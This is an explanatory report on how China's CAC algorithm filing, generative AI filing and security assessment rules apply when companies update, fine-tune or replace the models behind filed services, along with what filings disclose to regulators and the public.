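# How China's algorithm and generative AI filing rules handle model updates

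## The filing system and who must use it

China requires companies to file many public-facing algorithms and generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. A filing (备案) is an entry in an official record. The company describes its service, assesses the risks and receives a public number. The system began in 2022 with algorithms that choose posts and videos for social media feeds. It now also covers chatbots, image generators and other services that produce content. More than 700 million people in China used generative AI by June 2026, according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026). Companies retrain, replace and extend the models behind these services, often several times a year, but each filing stays the same until someone amends it.

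### The regulator and the meaning of filing

In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) calls the CAC the clear leader among the Chinese bodies that regulate AI and describes controlling online content as its core competence. The CAC works with provincial offices, which receive much of the paperwork. Six other bodies, including the ministries responsible for education, public security and industry, joined it in issuing the generative AI rules (Zou and Zhang, 2025, *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*).

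In Chinese administrative law, a company that needs a licence (许可) may not operate until an authority grants one, whereas a company that files informs the authority, and in principle its right to operate does not depend on the reply. Chinese lawyers disagree about which side of this distinction algorithm filing falls on. In *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, an article on the duty to file recommendation algorithms, Liu (2025) argues that the law should treat this filing as an "administrative fact", roughly an act of record-keeping that neither creates nor removes rights. Liu also criticises the unclear limits on what companies must file and the lack of proper rules on publication.

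The wording of the first rules fits that view. Article 24 of the recommendation provisions gives a provider ten working days after its service starts to complete the filing, so the service is already running when the regulator hears of it. For generative AI, however, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk who interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024, sets out two opposing readings in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reported that lawyers had observed many AI firms now merely registering their security assessments with local CAC offices, while Sheehan held that regulators had turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe.

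The interviews support Sheehan's view on chatbots. Officials get access to the product before launch and can keep it offline. They don't formally refuse a filing, since a company that falls short adjusts its model and tries again, but some companies may repeat this for a long time. Whether a filing is a record or works as a licence matters for updates, because a changed model calls for a correction to a record, while under a licence someone has to decide whether permission for the old model extends to the new one.

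### From recommendation feeds to chatbots

Sheehan traces the recommendation rules to 2017, when the Communist Party turned against the news and media apps of ByteDance, which later launched TikTok. Algorithms decided what users of those apps saw, and the Party regarded this as a threat to its power to set the public agenda. While drafting the rules, officials took on other grievances, including delivery riders' working conditions and unfair pricing. The resulting Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services took effect in March 2022. They gave users the right to switch recommendations off and created the algorithm registry, an online database in which developers disclose how they train and deploy their algorithms.

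These provisions cover more than recommendation in the usual sense. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview of Chinese AI rules by lawyers at the firm Han Kun (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), lists five kinds of algorithm: those that generate or synthesise content, personalise it, rank it, filter search results, or make scheduling decisions. The filing system therefore covered generated content from the start.

The second set of rules covers deep synthesis, the term in Chinese law for technology that generates or edits text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. According to Sheehan, Tencent popularised the phrase as a harmless-sounding substitute for "deepfakes". The CAC and two ministries completed the deep synthesis provisions on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they took effect in January 2023. The provisions use the same registry but require more companies to file. Article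 19 covers service providers and "technology supporters", the companies that supply the underlying technology to others. Han Kun (2023) concluded that companies at both the application layer and the model layer have to file. Bit Wise notes that Baidu filed twice for its ERNIE model, once as the provider of a consumer app and website and once as technology supporter for its business products.

Large models entered the registry before China had written any rules for them. TechNode's *China's cyberspace administration launches register for AI services* (2023) reports that the list of 41 entries the CAC published in June 2023 included large models alongside voice synthesis and customer service tools.

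The CAC published a draft of the third set, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, on 11 April 2023, and the final version took effect on 15 August. Zou and Zhang note that the draft would have required providers to fine-tune their models within three months of discovering unlawful content. The final text dropped the deadline, but providers must still remove such content through further training. Article 17 applies the filing procedure in the recommendation provisions to providers of generative AI services and adds a security assessment, a review of the service's risks and safeguards.

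Sheehan gives both political and administrative reasons for this borrowing. Information control is a central aim of all three sets of rules, so officials could ask the same kind of question about a chatbot as about a news feed. The CAC could also reuse the registry it had built and the people it had trained to run it, which made each new regulation easier to write and apply.

None of the three appears to have been replaced as of December 2026. Xie and colleagues treated all of them as current in April. On 20 November the CAC again named the Interim Measures as the basis for its filing work in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), its latest periodic notice of filed services. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion* that the measures on AI companions, which took effect in July 2026, supplement the existing framework. Companion services must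 still comply with the earlier filing duties.

Two projects could change this. On 3 July 2026 the CAC reopened consultation on a rewrite of the Measures for Internet Information Services, the basic internet regulation from 2000. The draft would expand the Measures from 27 articles to 94 and bring scattered duties on recommendation algorithms and generative AI into one framework, according to MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026). At the end of August, *China Legal Update*, by the Japanese lawyers Iteya, Moriwaki and colleagues (2026), still listed the rewrite as a draft. The other project is a national AI law. The weekly bulletin *网信产业动态周报* (2026) reported that a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised on 31 July to speed up work on it. Zou and Zhang explain that Chinese regulators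 use "interim" rules to try out an approach before they commit to higher-level law. The trial of the generative AI rules has now lasted more than three years.

### Three procedures

Article 17 mentions only algorithm filing, but the CAC has also created a stricter procedure, the generative AI filing (生成式人工智能服务备案), which companies often call large model filing. Chinese lawyers call this a "dual filing" system. One told Bit Wise that practice had come first and that formal law-making might follow. A third, lighter procedure, application registration (登记), is for companies whose product directly calls a model that someone else has already filed. Local offices had registered 105 such applications by the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*.

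| Procedure | Who uses it | Office | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing (算法备案) | Providers of covered services that use recommendation or deep synthesis algorithms, and companies that supply deep synthesis technology | National CAC, through the online registry | Within ten working days after launch, under the 2022 provisions |
| Generative AI filing (生成式人工智能服务备案) | Providers of public generative AI services, usually with their own model | Provincial office first, then the national CAC | Before launch |
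| Application registration (登记) | Providers of applications that directly call a filed model | Local CAC office | Before launch in practice |

Sources differ on which office handles generative AI filings. According to *Cybersecurity 2026*, by Fangda Partners lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), filings go to the provincial CAC, whereas the CAC's own notice describes services as completing their filing at the national office. Both descriptions fit the process in the city of Guangzhou's guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model, then passes the case to the national office, which reviews it again and issues the filing number. The guide describes the same process for application registrations, but the CAC's notice, which is the better authority on this point, assigns them to local offices. A registered application receives an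 "online number" instead of a filing number.

One product can need both an algorithm filing and a generative AI filing. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a company whose product has a generative model, a search algorithm and a ranking algorithm makes a generative AI filing for the model and algorithm filings for the other two. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed said instead that a company first makes an algorithm filing for the generative model itself and then, if the product is public-facing, a generative AI filing as well. Their account is closer to the text of Article 17, and it means that replacing one model may affect two records.

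### Which services must file

The duty to file depends on whether a service has "public opinion properties or capacity for social mobilization" (具有舆论属性或者社会动员能力). A service that meets this test is a covered service. The CAC and the Ministry of Public Security defined the phrase in 2018, in provisions on security assessments for internet services. The definition includes forums, blogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short video, livestreaming and similar services, as well as any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can mobilise people to take part in particular activities.

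Chatbots fit the test awkwardly because a user's exchange with one has no audience. Han Kun (2023), commenting on the Interim Measures, similarly noted that generative AI services mainly converse with users and do not publish, and suggested that this may be why the CAC removed a real-name requirement from the draft. But regulators have read the test broadly. Bit Wise found that it generally covers all public-facing generative AI, including chatbots and image generators that people reach through a programming interface. Some people in the industry reported that it had even covered products meant only for business customers. The Guangzhou guide goes further for recommendation algorithms. It tells every company to file if it uses them to provide internet information services, and that instruction does not include the test. Companies near the boundary therefore have little reason to assume they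 are exempt.

Article 2 of the Interim Measures, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), limits them to services that offer generated content to the public within mainland China. Companies, universities, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public are exempt. The April 2023 draft had no such exemption, and the CAC added it after public consultation, as Zou and Zhang describe. The exemption covers a good deal of activity. The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in May 2024, and Bit Wise notes that academic institutions had developed 60 of them, perhaps with no plan to put them online.

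Xie and colleagues also write that the Interim Measures do not cover news publishing, film production and artistic creation. The exception in Article 2 is narrower. Where the state has separate rules for using generative AI in those fields, those rules apply.

Because of the exemption, these measures don't require a company with a filed chatbot to involve the CAC while it trains and tests a successor model internally. Filing becomes a question when the company offers the successor to the public.

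### What counts as a model update

A model update is any change to a deployed model or its safeguards. Suppose that a company has filed a chatbot that answers questions in text. It could make four quite different changes:

- It adds a filter, such as a longer list of blocked keywords. Users see different answers, but the model is the same.
- It fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a relatively small set of examples, perhaps so that it handles medical questions more carefully.
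- It installs new weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. The product keeps its name while a different model produces the answers.
- It adds a function, so that the chatbot now also generates images.

Some changes extend a service to new types of device. A filing completed in November 2026 added tablets and laptops to Apple's generative AI service in China, according to a headline from the financial news outlet Yicai (2026).

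A filing describes a service as it was at the time of filing. For an algorithm filing, Article 24 requires the provider's name, the form of service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text for publication. A new function may make the entry on the form of service wrong. Changing the model's weights can leave nearly every entry correct, but the self-assessment then covers a model that is no longer running. The gap between the filing and the current service is wider for generative AI, because officials also test the product through accounts that the company sets up for them, and their results apply to the version they tested.

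The regulators cause some of these changes themselves. Bit Wise's interviewees described repeated rounds of fine-tuning during the review, until the CAC was satisfied with the model's behaviour. After launch, a provider that finds unlawful output has to train the model not to produce it again. Requiring a new review for every such repair would give providers a reason to delay repairs, while never requiring one would let a company release an untested model under an old filing number. The rules on which changes a provider must report therefore affect both risks.

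## What the law requires when a filed service changes

When a filed service changes, Chinese law may require its provider to amend the filing, carry out a new security assessment, or both. The duty to amend depends on whether the change affects the information in the filing, while the need for a new assessment depends mainly on what the service can do, how many people use it and whether its safeguards have failed. None of the rules requires either step solely because the provider releases a new model version.

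### The deadlines in Article 24

Article 24 of the recommendation provisions sets all the filing deadlines. A provider must file within ten working days of launching its service. If the filed information changes, the provider has ten working days from the change to complete a change filing (变更), which amends the existing entry. A provider that ends its service has twenty working days to cancel the filing and must also "make appropriate arrangements" (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated by Creemers and Webster, 2022).

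Each period starts after the event, so a company may change its service first and report the change afterwards. Article 25 gives the regulator thirty working days to accept complete filing materials, issue a number and publish the entry, or to refuse incomplete materials and explain why. It has no separate provisions for amendments, which leaves unclear whether officials may reject a change for reasons other than missing paperwork, and what happens to the changed service if they do.

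Filings also take longer than the statutory period. Han Kun found in 2023 that a first algorithm filing usually took two to three months because officials often asked for corrections to the documents. If amendments take as long, a company that changes its model every quarter will have the next version ready at about the time the last one appears in the registry.

### How the later rules borrow these deadlines

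The deep synthesis provisions and the generative AI measures set no filing deadlines of their own. Article 19 of the deep synthesis provisions requires providers of covered services to file, amend and cancel in accordance with the recommendation provisions. Technology supporters must do the same "by reference" (参照), a phrase Chinese drafters use when they extend a rule to a similar case. A company that supplies a voice model to an app developer and the developer itself must therefore each keep their own filing current. Article 19 does not coordinate the two filings. For example, it does not require the supplier to warn the developer before changing the model.

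Article 17 of the Interim Measures uses almost the same wording for filing, change and cancellation, so Article 24's deadline of ten working days applies to chatbots too. Article 17 also requires the security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions".

The April 2023 draft was more specific than the final text. Article 6 of the draft would have required every provider of a public generative AI product to submit a security assessment to the national CAC before offering the service, following the 2018 provisions on security assessments. The final Article 17 applies only to covered services and omits the word "before", the national CAC as recipient and the reference to the 2018 provisions. Comparing the two texts in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), Han Kun noted that the final text's "relevant state provisions" may be wider than the 2018 provisions. This wording let the CAC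 develop a stricter procedure without amending the measures, but it also made it harder for companies to work out from the published rules what an update requires.

The Guangzhou guide bases the generative AI filing on Article 17, which would make the ten-day deadline for changes apply. But first filings already depart from Article 24 in practice, because providers of generative AI services complete them before launch. Officials who want to see a chatbot before its public release could reasonably want to see its replacement early too, though neither article expressly requires a company to wait for their approval.

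### A change in the filed information or in the model

Article 24 requires a provider to file a change when its "filed information" (备案信息) changes. The article lists six items of filed information, from the provider's name to the text for publication, followed by "and other such information", so the online form can add items. The model is not one of the six, but the self-assessment report is, and it describes the algorithm. Whether a company must report a new model therefore depends largely on that report.

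On a narrow reading, a provider has to act only when a specific entry in its filing becomes wrong, for example because the company has a new name or the service enters a new field. Article 8 of the recommendation provisions supports this reading. It requires providers to regularly review, assess and verify their algorithmic mechanisms, models, data and results. The drafters named models in this duty of internal review but not in the filing duty in Article 24. The narrow reading is also practical, because recommendation algorithms learn continually from user behaviour and a provider that had to report every round of retraining would be filing constantly.

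The self-assessment report is filed information like any other item, so on a broader reading, a company that installs a different model would have to submit a new report. The contents of the form strengthen this argument. According to Han Kun, it has separate parts for the company, the algorithm, and the product and its functions, and the self-assessment covers security measures in some detail. Some of this information is public. In *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, Wang and Yang (2024), two lawyers at the firm Guantao, list the algorithm's name, basic principles, operating mechanism, uses and purpose among the published details. A new model that works differently could make the published description wrong as well.

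The broad reading has no lower limit, because if a replacement model makes the self-assessment out of date, so does a fine-tune, to a smaller degree. The narrow reading fits the wording better and is the only one a company could apply to every update. But it leads to an odd result when a company replaces its model completely, because the registry would keep the retired model's risk assessment and treat it as current.

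Under both readings, the duty to amend a filing depends on how the company worded it. A provider that named a model version or described its architecture will have to amend its entry sooner than one that wrote only that it uses a large language model, so companies that expect frequent updates have a reason to describe their systems in general terms. Liu's criticism that the limits of the filing duty are unclear applies to changes as much as to first filings.

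### When a provider must repeat the security assessment

The 2018 provisions that define covered services also determine when a provider must assess its service. Their translator, Creemers (2018), in *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China*, observed that they added no new limits on content and instead increased the amount of self-inspection. Under Article 3, a provider must carry out an assessment in any of these situations:

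- It launches a covered service or adds a function of that kind to an existing service.
- It uses new technology or a new application that causes a major change in the service's functions, technical methods or basic resources, and this leads to a major change in the service's capacity to influence opinion or mobilise people.
- Its user base grows markedly, with the same effect on that capacity.
- Unlawful or harmful information has spread, which indicates that the existing safeguards cannot control the risk.
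- A cyberspace office or police authority at city level or above orders an assessment in writing.

Article 7 requires a provider to submit its report before a launch, or before a new function or technology goes online. In the other three situations, the report is due within thirty working days after the event. Article 24 has no such requirement to report before release; the company changes the service and then reports. A company that adds a major function must therefore submit an assessment before release and amend its algorithm filing within ten working days afterwards.

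The provider may do the assessment itself or hire a third party. The provider then sends the report to the local cyberspace office and the police, who review it on paper and can inspect the provider's premises or order it to repeat the assessment. The 2018 provisions do not require the provider to wait for the result of this review before going ahead.

Replacing a model clearly changes a service's technical methods, but the trigger for new technology also requires an effect on public opinion or mobilisation. A chatbot that writes better prose for the same users in the same private conversations may not meet that condition, but one whose new model can publish posts for its users more plausibly meets it. The 2018 provisions give no method for measuring the effect, and the provider is the first to judge whether its own product has it.

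The required contents of the assessment also reflect the services of 2018. Article 5 lists eight points, among them security staff, checks of users' identity, logs, complaint handling, and help for the authorities in supervision and investigations. Several concern unlawful information in places such as account names, posts and comments. None requires tests of a model's answers, so a provider that replaced its model could cover all eight points without testing the new model's answers. The provider must also assess in general whether new technology is lawful and whether its controls work, which could include such tests.

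Other authorities have their own assessments. Han Kun reports that the police are in practice the main contact for the 2018 procedure, and that the industry ministry has run a separate scheme for new internet technology since 2016. CAC provisions from 2017 cover online news services. They have similar triggers and require the provider to ask the CAC for an official assessment within ten working days of completing its own.

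The deep synthesis provisions add two triggers. Article 20 requires an assessment when a provider develops and launches a new product, application or function that has public opinion properties or capacity for social mobilization. Unlike the 2018 trigger for new technology, this one does not depend on a major change. Article 15 applies to technology supporters as well as providers and is the closest these rules come to regulating models directly. Anyone who supplies "models, templates and other tools" that can generate or edit faces, voices or other biometric information must assess them or have a specialist body do so. The same applies to tools for generating special objects or scenes that may affect national security, the national image or the public interest.

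Article 15 applies to the supply of a tool with certain abilities, so a company that replaces an image model that can't alter faces with one that can has to assess the new model. If the old model could already alter faces, it is less clear whether its assessment also covers the new one, because the new version could count as either a new tool or an improvement of the old one.

### The companion-service measures

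The most explicit rules on change cover only a small part of the market. They are in the final Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, which the CAC and four other government bodies issued on 10 April 2026 and which took effect on 15 July. The measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. They do not cover customer service bots, work assistants or educational tools that offer no such interaction.

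Article 22 requires a provider to assess its service and report to the provincial cyberspace office when it launches the service or adds related functions, when new technology causes a major change in the service, when the service has at least one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or when a security risk may affect national security or the public interest. The CAC and other departments can specify further situations, and cyberspace offices at provincial level or above can order an assessment. The law firm City-Yuwa published a full Japanese translation of the measures, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), and Xie and colleagues reproduce the Article 22 list in Chinese.

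The drafters clearly worked from the 2018 list, with two changes that matter for model updates. First, a major change in the service now triggers an assessment without proof that it affects public opinion. If a company replaces the model behind a virtual companion and the character starts to behave quite differently, it would be hard to argue that the trigger does not apply. Second, fixed thresholds replace "markedly" growing user numbers. Article 22 does not contain the 2018 deadlines, so it is unclear whether a provider must submit the report before an upgrade or may submit it afterwards. It is also unclear whether a service that stays above a user threshold must repeat the assessment periodically.

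Other articles in the companion-service measures treat updates as a routine part of running a service. Article 10 requires providers to set security requirements for deployment, operation, upgrades and termination, and to introduce safeguards at the same time as the functions they protect. Under Article 11, providers must check their training data routinely, update it regularly and assess the safety of any synthetic data they use to train models or improve key capabilities. Article 16 restricts fine-tuning on conversations, because a provider generally needs the user's separate consent before it trains a model on sensitive personal information from those conversations.

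Article 26 repeats the duty to file, amend and cancel under the recommendation provisions, then adds an annual check of the filing materials by the cyberspace authorities. Under Article 27, provincial offices must also review the assessment reports every year. The earlier rules contain no equivalent annual check. The new check gives officials a yearly chance to compare a filing with the current product, even if the provider decided that none of its updates required an amendment. Its usefulness will depend on whether officials examine the product or only the documents.

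### Retraining to correct unlawful output

The law itself also causes updates. Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures, a provider that discovers unlawful content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem and report to the authorities. In the English translation hosted by CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, the correction involves "measures such as model optimization training", which usually means a fine-tune.

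Han Kun's comparison shows that the April 2023 draft was stricter in some respects. Providers would have had three months to retrain a model after they found, or a user reported, any output that violated the measures, and filtering alone would not have been enough. Since the draft also required generated content to be true and accurate, a user's report of an ordinary factual error could have started the three months. Companies would have constantly faced new retraining deadlines for errors that developers could not reliably eliminate through training.

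Besides dropping the deadline, the final text limits the duty to unlawful content. It no longer says that filtering is insufficient, and the words "such as" allow other corrections. A provider could therefore argue that a filter solves a minor problem, even though the model could still produce the content. The final text also adds one requirement that was not in the draft, which is that the provider must report the unlawful content to the authorities.

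Retraining a model to stop unlawful output changes the model, but the measures do not exempt this change from the filing rules or set a separate procedure for it. The report under Article 14 concerns the unlawful content and does not amend the filing. If the spread of the content shows that the safeguards are inadequate, the 2018 provisions also require a security assessment within thirty working days. The provider can therefore stop the output and retrain the model immediately, and assess the service later.

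Article 24 would not delay the repair either, even on the broad reading, because its ten-working-day period begins only after the change. A rule requiring official clearance of every new version would delay it. If clearance took the two to three months that Han Kun reported for a first algorithm filing, the public would keep using the faulty model in the meantime, unless the company suspended the service or relied on a filter.

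### Six changes to one chatbot

Suppose a company runs a public chatbot that answers questions in text. The chatbot is a covered service but not a companion service, and the company has completed its filings. The table shows how the rules apply to six possible changes.

| Change | Change filing under Article 24 | New security assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The company changes its name | Yes, within ten working days | No |
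| It tightens a filter | Unclear, probably no | No, unless the spread of unlawful content made the filter necessary |
| It fine-tunes the model on new data | Unclear; yes if the field of application changes | Unclear, probably no for a small adjustment |
| It replaces the weights and keeps the product name | Unclear | Unclear; depends on the effect on opinion or mobilisation |
| It adds image generation | Yes | Yes, before release |
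| It extends the service to a new device | Unclear; yes if the filing specifies devices | No, unless user growth has a major effect on opinion or mobilisation |

The rule is clearest for a change of name, which also affects safety the least. Article 24 lists the provider's name among the items to be filed, so the company must amend its entry even though users receive the same answers as before.

Article 9 of the recommendation provisions requires providers to build and improve databases of features that identify unlawful and harmful information, so filters are expected to change often. Requiring an amendment to the filing for every new keyword would make little sense, but a company that described its filter in detail in the self-assessment may have to correct that description. The filing and assessment rules also do not distinguish between tightening a filter and loosening it. If a company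 removed half its blocked keywords, no trigger in those rules would clearly apply until something went wrong, though the company would remain responsible for what its chatbot produced.

Whether or not a company must amend its filing, its fine-tuning must comply with Article 7 of the Interim Measures, which covers optimisation training as well as the original training. The new data must come from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and meet the rules on personal information. Under Article 19, officials can later require the company to explain the data's source, size and type. Training a general chatbot to answer medical questions more cautiously does not change the field of application listed in its filing. If the company then markets the chatbot as a health adviser, that entry may become wrong, and the duty to amend becomes much clearer.

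Replacing the weights is the hardest case, because it can alter every answer while the name, form of service, field and algorithm type stay the same. The company must amend the filing if the entry names the old model or describes features that the new one lacks. Otherwise, it must amend only if the outdated self-assessment counts as a change in filed information. Article 20 of the deep synthesis provisions requires a security assessment if the new model adds a function with public opinion properties, but does not clearly require one if the model only performs the old functions better.

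The rules apply to services, and one service can run on several models over time, so the company's duties can depend on whether it releases a model under a new product name. If it released the same weights as a separate chatbot, it would be launching a new service, which requires a first filing and an assessment before launch. Its duties are less certain if it installs them in the existing product, even though this exposes the public to the same model and probably reaches more people at once.

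The law is much clearer when a company adds image generation. This changes the form of service and the product functions in the filing, and regulators read the test for covered services broadly enough that the company should treat the addition as a new function under both the 2018 provisions and the deep synthesis provisions. If the tool can edit faces, Article 15 also requires an assessment. Han Kun notes that the registry puts all deep synthesis algorithms under one type, "generative or synthetic (deep synthesis)", so the algorithm type would stay the same. But the company may use a second model for the images, and Article 24 does not make clear whether that requires an amendment to the existing filing or a separate one.

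Extending a service to a new device may not change the model. Whether the company must amend its filing depends on how it described the product and the form of service. An entry for a phone app becomes incomplete when the company adds a laptop version, but an entry for "an online chatbot" may remain accurate. Apple, for example, submitted a change filing for tablets and laptops in November 2026.

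### No definition of a significant model change

None of these rules defines a significant model change. The nearest term is "major change", which the 2018 provisions and the companion-service measures apply to the service but do not define. Article 23 of the deep synthesis provisions defines terms such as "training data" and "technology supporter", and Article 22 of the Interim Measures defines generative AI technology, providers and users. Neither defines a model version, update or replacement. A national technical standard covers retesting after updates but does not specify when a provider must amend its filing.

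The rules also have no numerical measure of how much a model has changed, such as the computing power used for further training or a difference in test results. The companion-service measures set thresholds of one million registered users and 100,000 monthly active users, but these depend on the size of the audience, not changes to the model.

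## What companies disclose to the regulator and to the public

A provider must amend its filing when the filed information changes, so what the filing contains largely determines which updates the CAC learns about. The CAC receives far more information than the public does. Companies give it their training data sources, risk assessments, lists of blocked words and, for generative AI, working accounts on the product. The public can read a short description of an algorithm, but for a generative AI service the official list contains little more than the service's name, company, location and filing number.

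### The algorithm filing form

A company files an algorithm online in two stages. According to the Guangzhou guide, it first enters its own details and can add an algorithm only after officials approve them. These details include basic facts about the business and, according to Liu, the person responsible for algorithm security. The company also submits a letter of commitment and a statement of how it meets its responsibility for algorithm security (落实算法安全主体责任基本情况). It must have a dedicated body for this work, internal security rules and an emergency procedure. All of this concerns the organisation, so it can stay accurate when the company changes its model.

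In the second stage, the company chooses one of the five algorithm types. Wang and Yang's working definitions of these types are broad. A personalisation algorithm, for example, is one that uses data about users or their behaviour to decide what each user sees. A company could replace a simple statistical model with a large neural network and still have an algorithm of the same type.

The form requires more detail about data. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, examined the registry's publicly available user manual, which contained screenshots of the form. One page had fields for the name and source of every open-source and self-built dataset used to train the model. Providers also had to state whether the algorithm's inputs included biometric or other personal information. Two further sections were titled "Algorithm Strategy" and "Algorithm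 Risk and Prevention Mechanism", but the manual had no screenshots of them, so Sheehan and Du could not establish what companies had to enter there.

If the CAC's form still asks companies to list their datasets, retraining affects the answers on it more than the wording of Article 24 suggests. When a company fine-tunes a filed model on a new set of medical conversations, its list becomes incomplete, even if the product looks the same. A video app that retrains its feed every night on its own viewing records may never need to update the list, because the dataset's name stays the same as its contents grow.

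The company uploads its self-assessment report as a PDF. Han Kun considered this report and the statement of responsibility the more important documents in the filing. Outsiders cannot read the reports, so Sheehan and Du could not tell how companies had to define security, and thought the assessments could range from cursory to comprehensive.

The company also describes the product and its functions or, if it only supplies technology to others, how it provides that service. Finally, it drafts the text it proposes for publication (拟公示内容).

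### The generative AI filing

For a generative AI filing, a company fills in a form about its business, the product's functions, the way the algorithm works, the training data, content moderation and the places where users can download the product. The Guangzhou guide also requires six documents:

- The security assessment report, in which the company sets out the service's risks and safeguards.
- The service agreement, which is the contract with users.
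- The privacy policy.
- The data annotation rules, which are the instructions for people who label training examples or judge which of two answers is better.
- The list of blocked keywords.
- The test questions that the company uses to check the model's answers.

Bit Wise lists the same documents, except the privacy policy, as appendices to the filing. It notes that the state has published detailed technical guidelines for them, including minimum sizes for the test sets.

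The security assessment report has changed the most since the measures took effect. In August 2023, Han Kun reported that no detailed rules for assessing generative AI existed yet. In practice, companies covered their organisation, staffing, data security and operations, with separate checks of account management, content review and individual functions. A technical document of February 2024, the *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, added requirements for training data, the model and the safeguards around it. In *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*, Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University writes that this was the first time a national body had defined what an assessment of AI algorithms should contain. The document was not legally binding, and Jia expected its effect to depend on how regulators, companies and outside assessors used it. Since then, the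 guidance has called for findings about the model as well as the company, and the findings about the model go out of date when a company replaces it.

The company also gives officials direct access to the service. The guide asks for details of the programming interface and two kinds of test account, one with the company's added content filters and one without. Officials can then compare what an ordinary user would see with what the model produces before filtering. If the model answers a banned question on the unfiltered account but refuses on the filtered one, the company is relying on its filters for safety.

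Officials use the two accounts to test a service before launch, but they could also use them to recognise updates. A change to the filters affects only the filtered account, whereas new weights change the answers on both. Officials who repeated the same questions every few months could roughly tell the two kinds of update apart, if they allowed for the normal variation in a chatbot's wording. The guide does not require companies to keep the accounts open after the filing or to connect them to the latest version of the model.

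### Source code and weights

Sheehan and Du found no sign in the registry's user manual that companies must give the government direct access to their algorithms or the underlying code, as some observers had thought when the registry opened. Further reporting supported their conclusion. For generative AI, the Guangzhou guide lists descriptions, documents and accounts for companies to submit, but not source code or weights.

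The authorities may still obtain more during an inspection. Article 19 of the Interim Measures then requires providers to explain their training data, annotation rules and algorithms, and to give necessary technical and data support. Officials could interpret "support" broadly. Even the ordinary filing contains material competitors would want, such as dataset names and annotation rules. Liu notes that the recommendation provisions require regulators to keep trade secrets confidential.

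Without the weights, officials cannot directly compare the model in service with the model in the filing. A company could make that comparison possible without handing over the weights by filing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file of weights that changes if any number in the file changes. The guide does not require one. A hash could show that a model had changed but not by how much, because a tiny fine-tune and a complete replacement would both change it.

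### Public descriptions of algorithms

The algorithm registry shows the company, the type of algorithm and the filing number, together with the company's answers under four headings: basic principle, operating mechanism, uses and purpose. When the CAC released the first thirty entries in August 2022, Sheehan and Du found that most filled a single page and contained almost no meaningful detail. The entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media platform, described a calculation that can be written as:

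(search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

Sheehan and Du remarked that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed this. Weibo could also change the whole ranking by changing how it measures any of the four quantities, and the formula would still be correct.

Many companies repeat these descriptions on their own websites, and some give more detail. Alibaba's online storage service explains its content-safety algorithm in *阿里云盘算法服务说明*. The algorithm classifies files with deep learning, knowledge graphs and time-series models, gives each result a confidence level and handles the file accordingly. If the company replaced these components with one large language model, it would have to rewrite the description.

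Some of the extra detail concerns the product rather than the model. Quark, Alibaba's search and AI app, publishes a separate description of each algorithm in *夸克算法原理及数据处理情况说明*. The description of the algorithm that recognises text in photographs names the two menu functions that use the algorithm and several export formats, including PDF and Excel. This description is therefore more likely to become inaccurate if Quark renames a menu item than if it installs a better recognition model.

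Alibaba's description of its chatbot Qwen, *千问算法及模型备案信息说明*, shows how little a public entry can reveal about a large model. It calls the algorithm "an interactive, multi-capability AI technology dedicated to responding to human instructions". The user supplies text, code, an image, audio, video or an office document, and a filter checks the input. If the input fails, the user gets a standard safe reply. Otherwise a pre-trained model produces an answer, a second filter checks it, and the system may process the result further, for example by resizing an image. The listed uses include writing, translation, making tables and generating images and speech.

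The description leaves out:

- the version of the model and the date of its release
- its size and architecture
- the names and sources of the training datasets
- the rules that the two filters apply
- any test results
- the date when Alibaba last revised the description

This description would fit almost any recent chatbot that handles several kinds of media, so Alibaba could replace the model repeatedly without changing the text. Parts of the text already seem to date from an earlier stage of the product, since they describe writing emails and listing outlines as abilities the algorithm will gradually acquire. The notice also tells users that Alibaba may train the model on their conversations, after removing identifying details, to keep adjusting it, but it does not state when or how the model last changed.

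### The public list of generative AI services

The CAC publishes even less about generative AI services. The entries in its first list, released in April 2024, contained the model's name, the company that filed it, the territory and the filing number, according to *China*, a news item from the legal information service DataGuidance. The list covered 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, according to the CAC's November notice.

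This list is separate from the algorithm registry. According to Bit Wise, provincial offices announce new filings on their own channels and the national CAC collects them periodically. Beijing had 319 filed services by 24 September 2026, including 22 new ones, according to Beijing Daily's *北京市新增22款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). The authorities publish only completed filings, so the public cannot see how many companies are still waiting or have given up.

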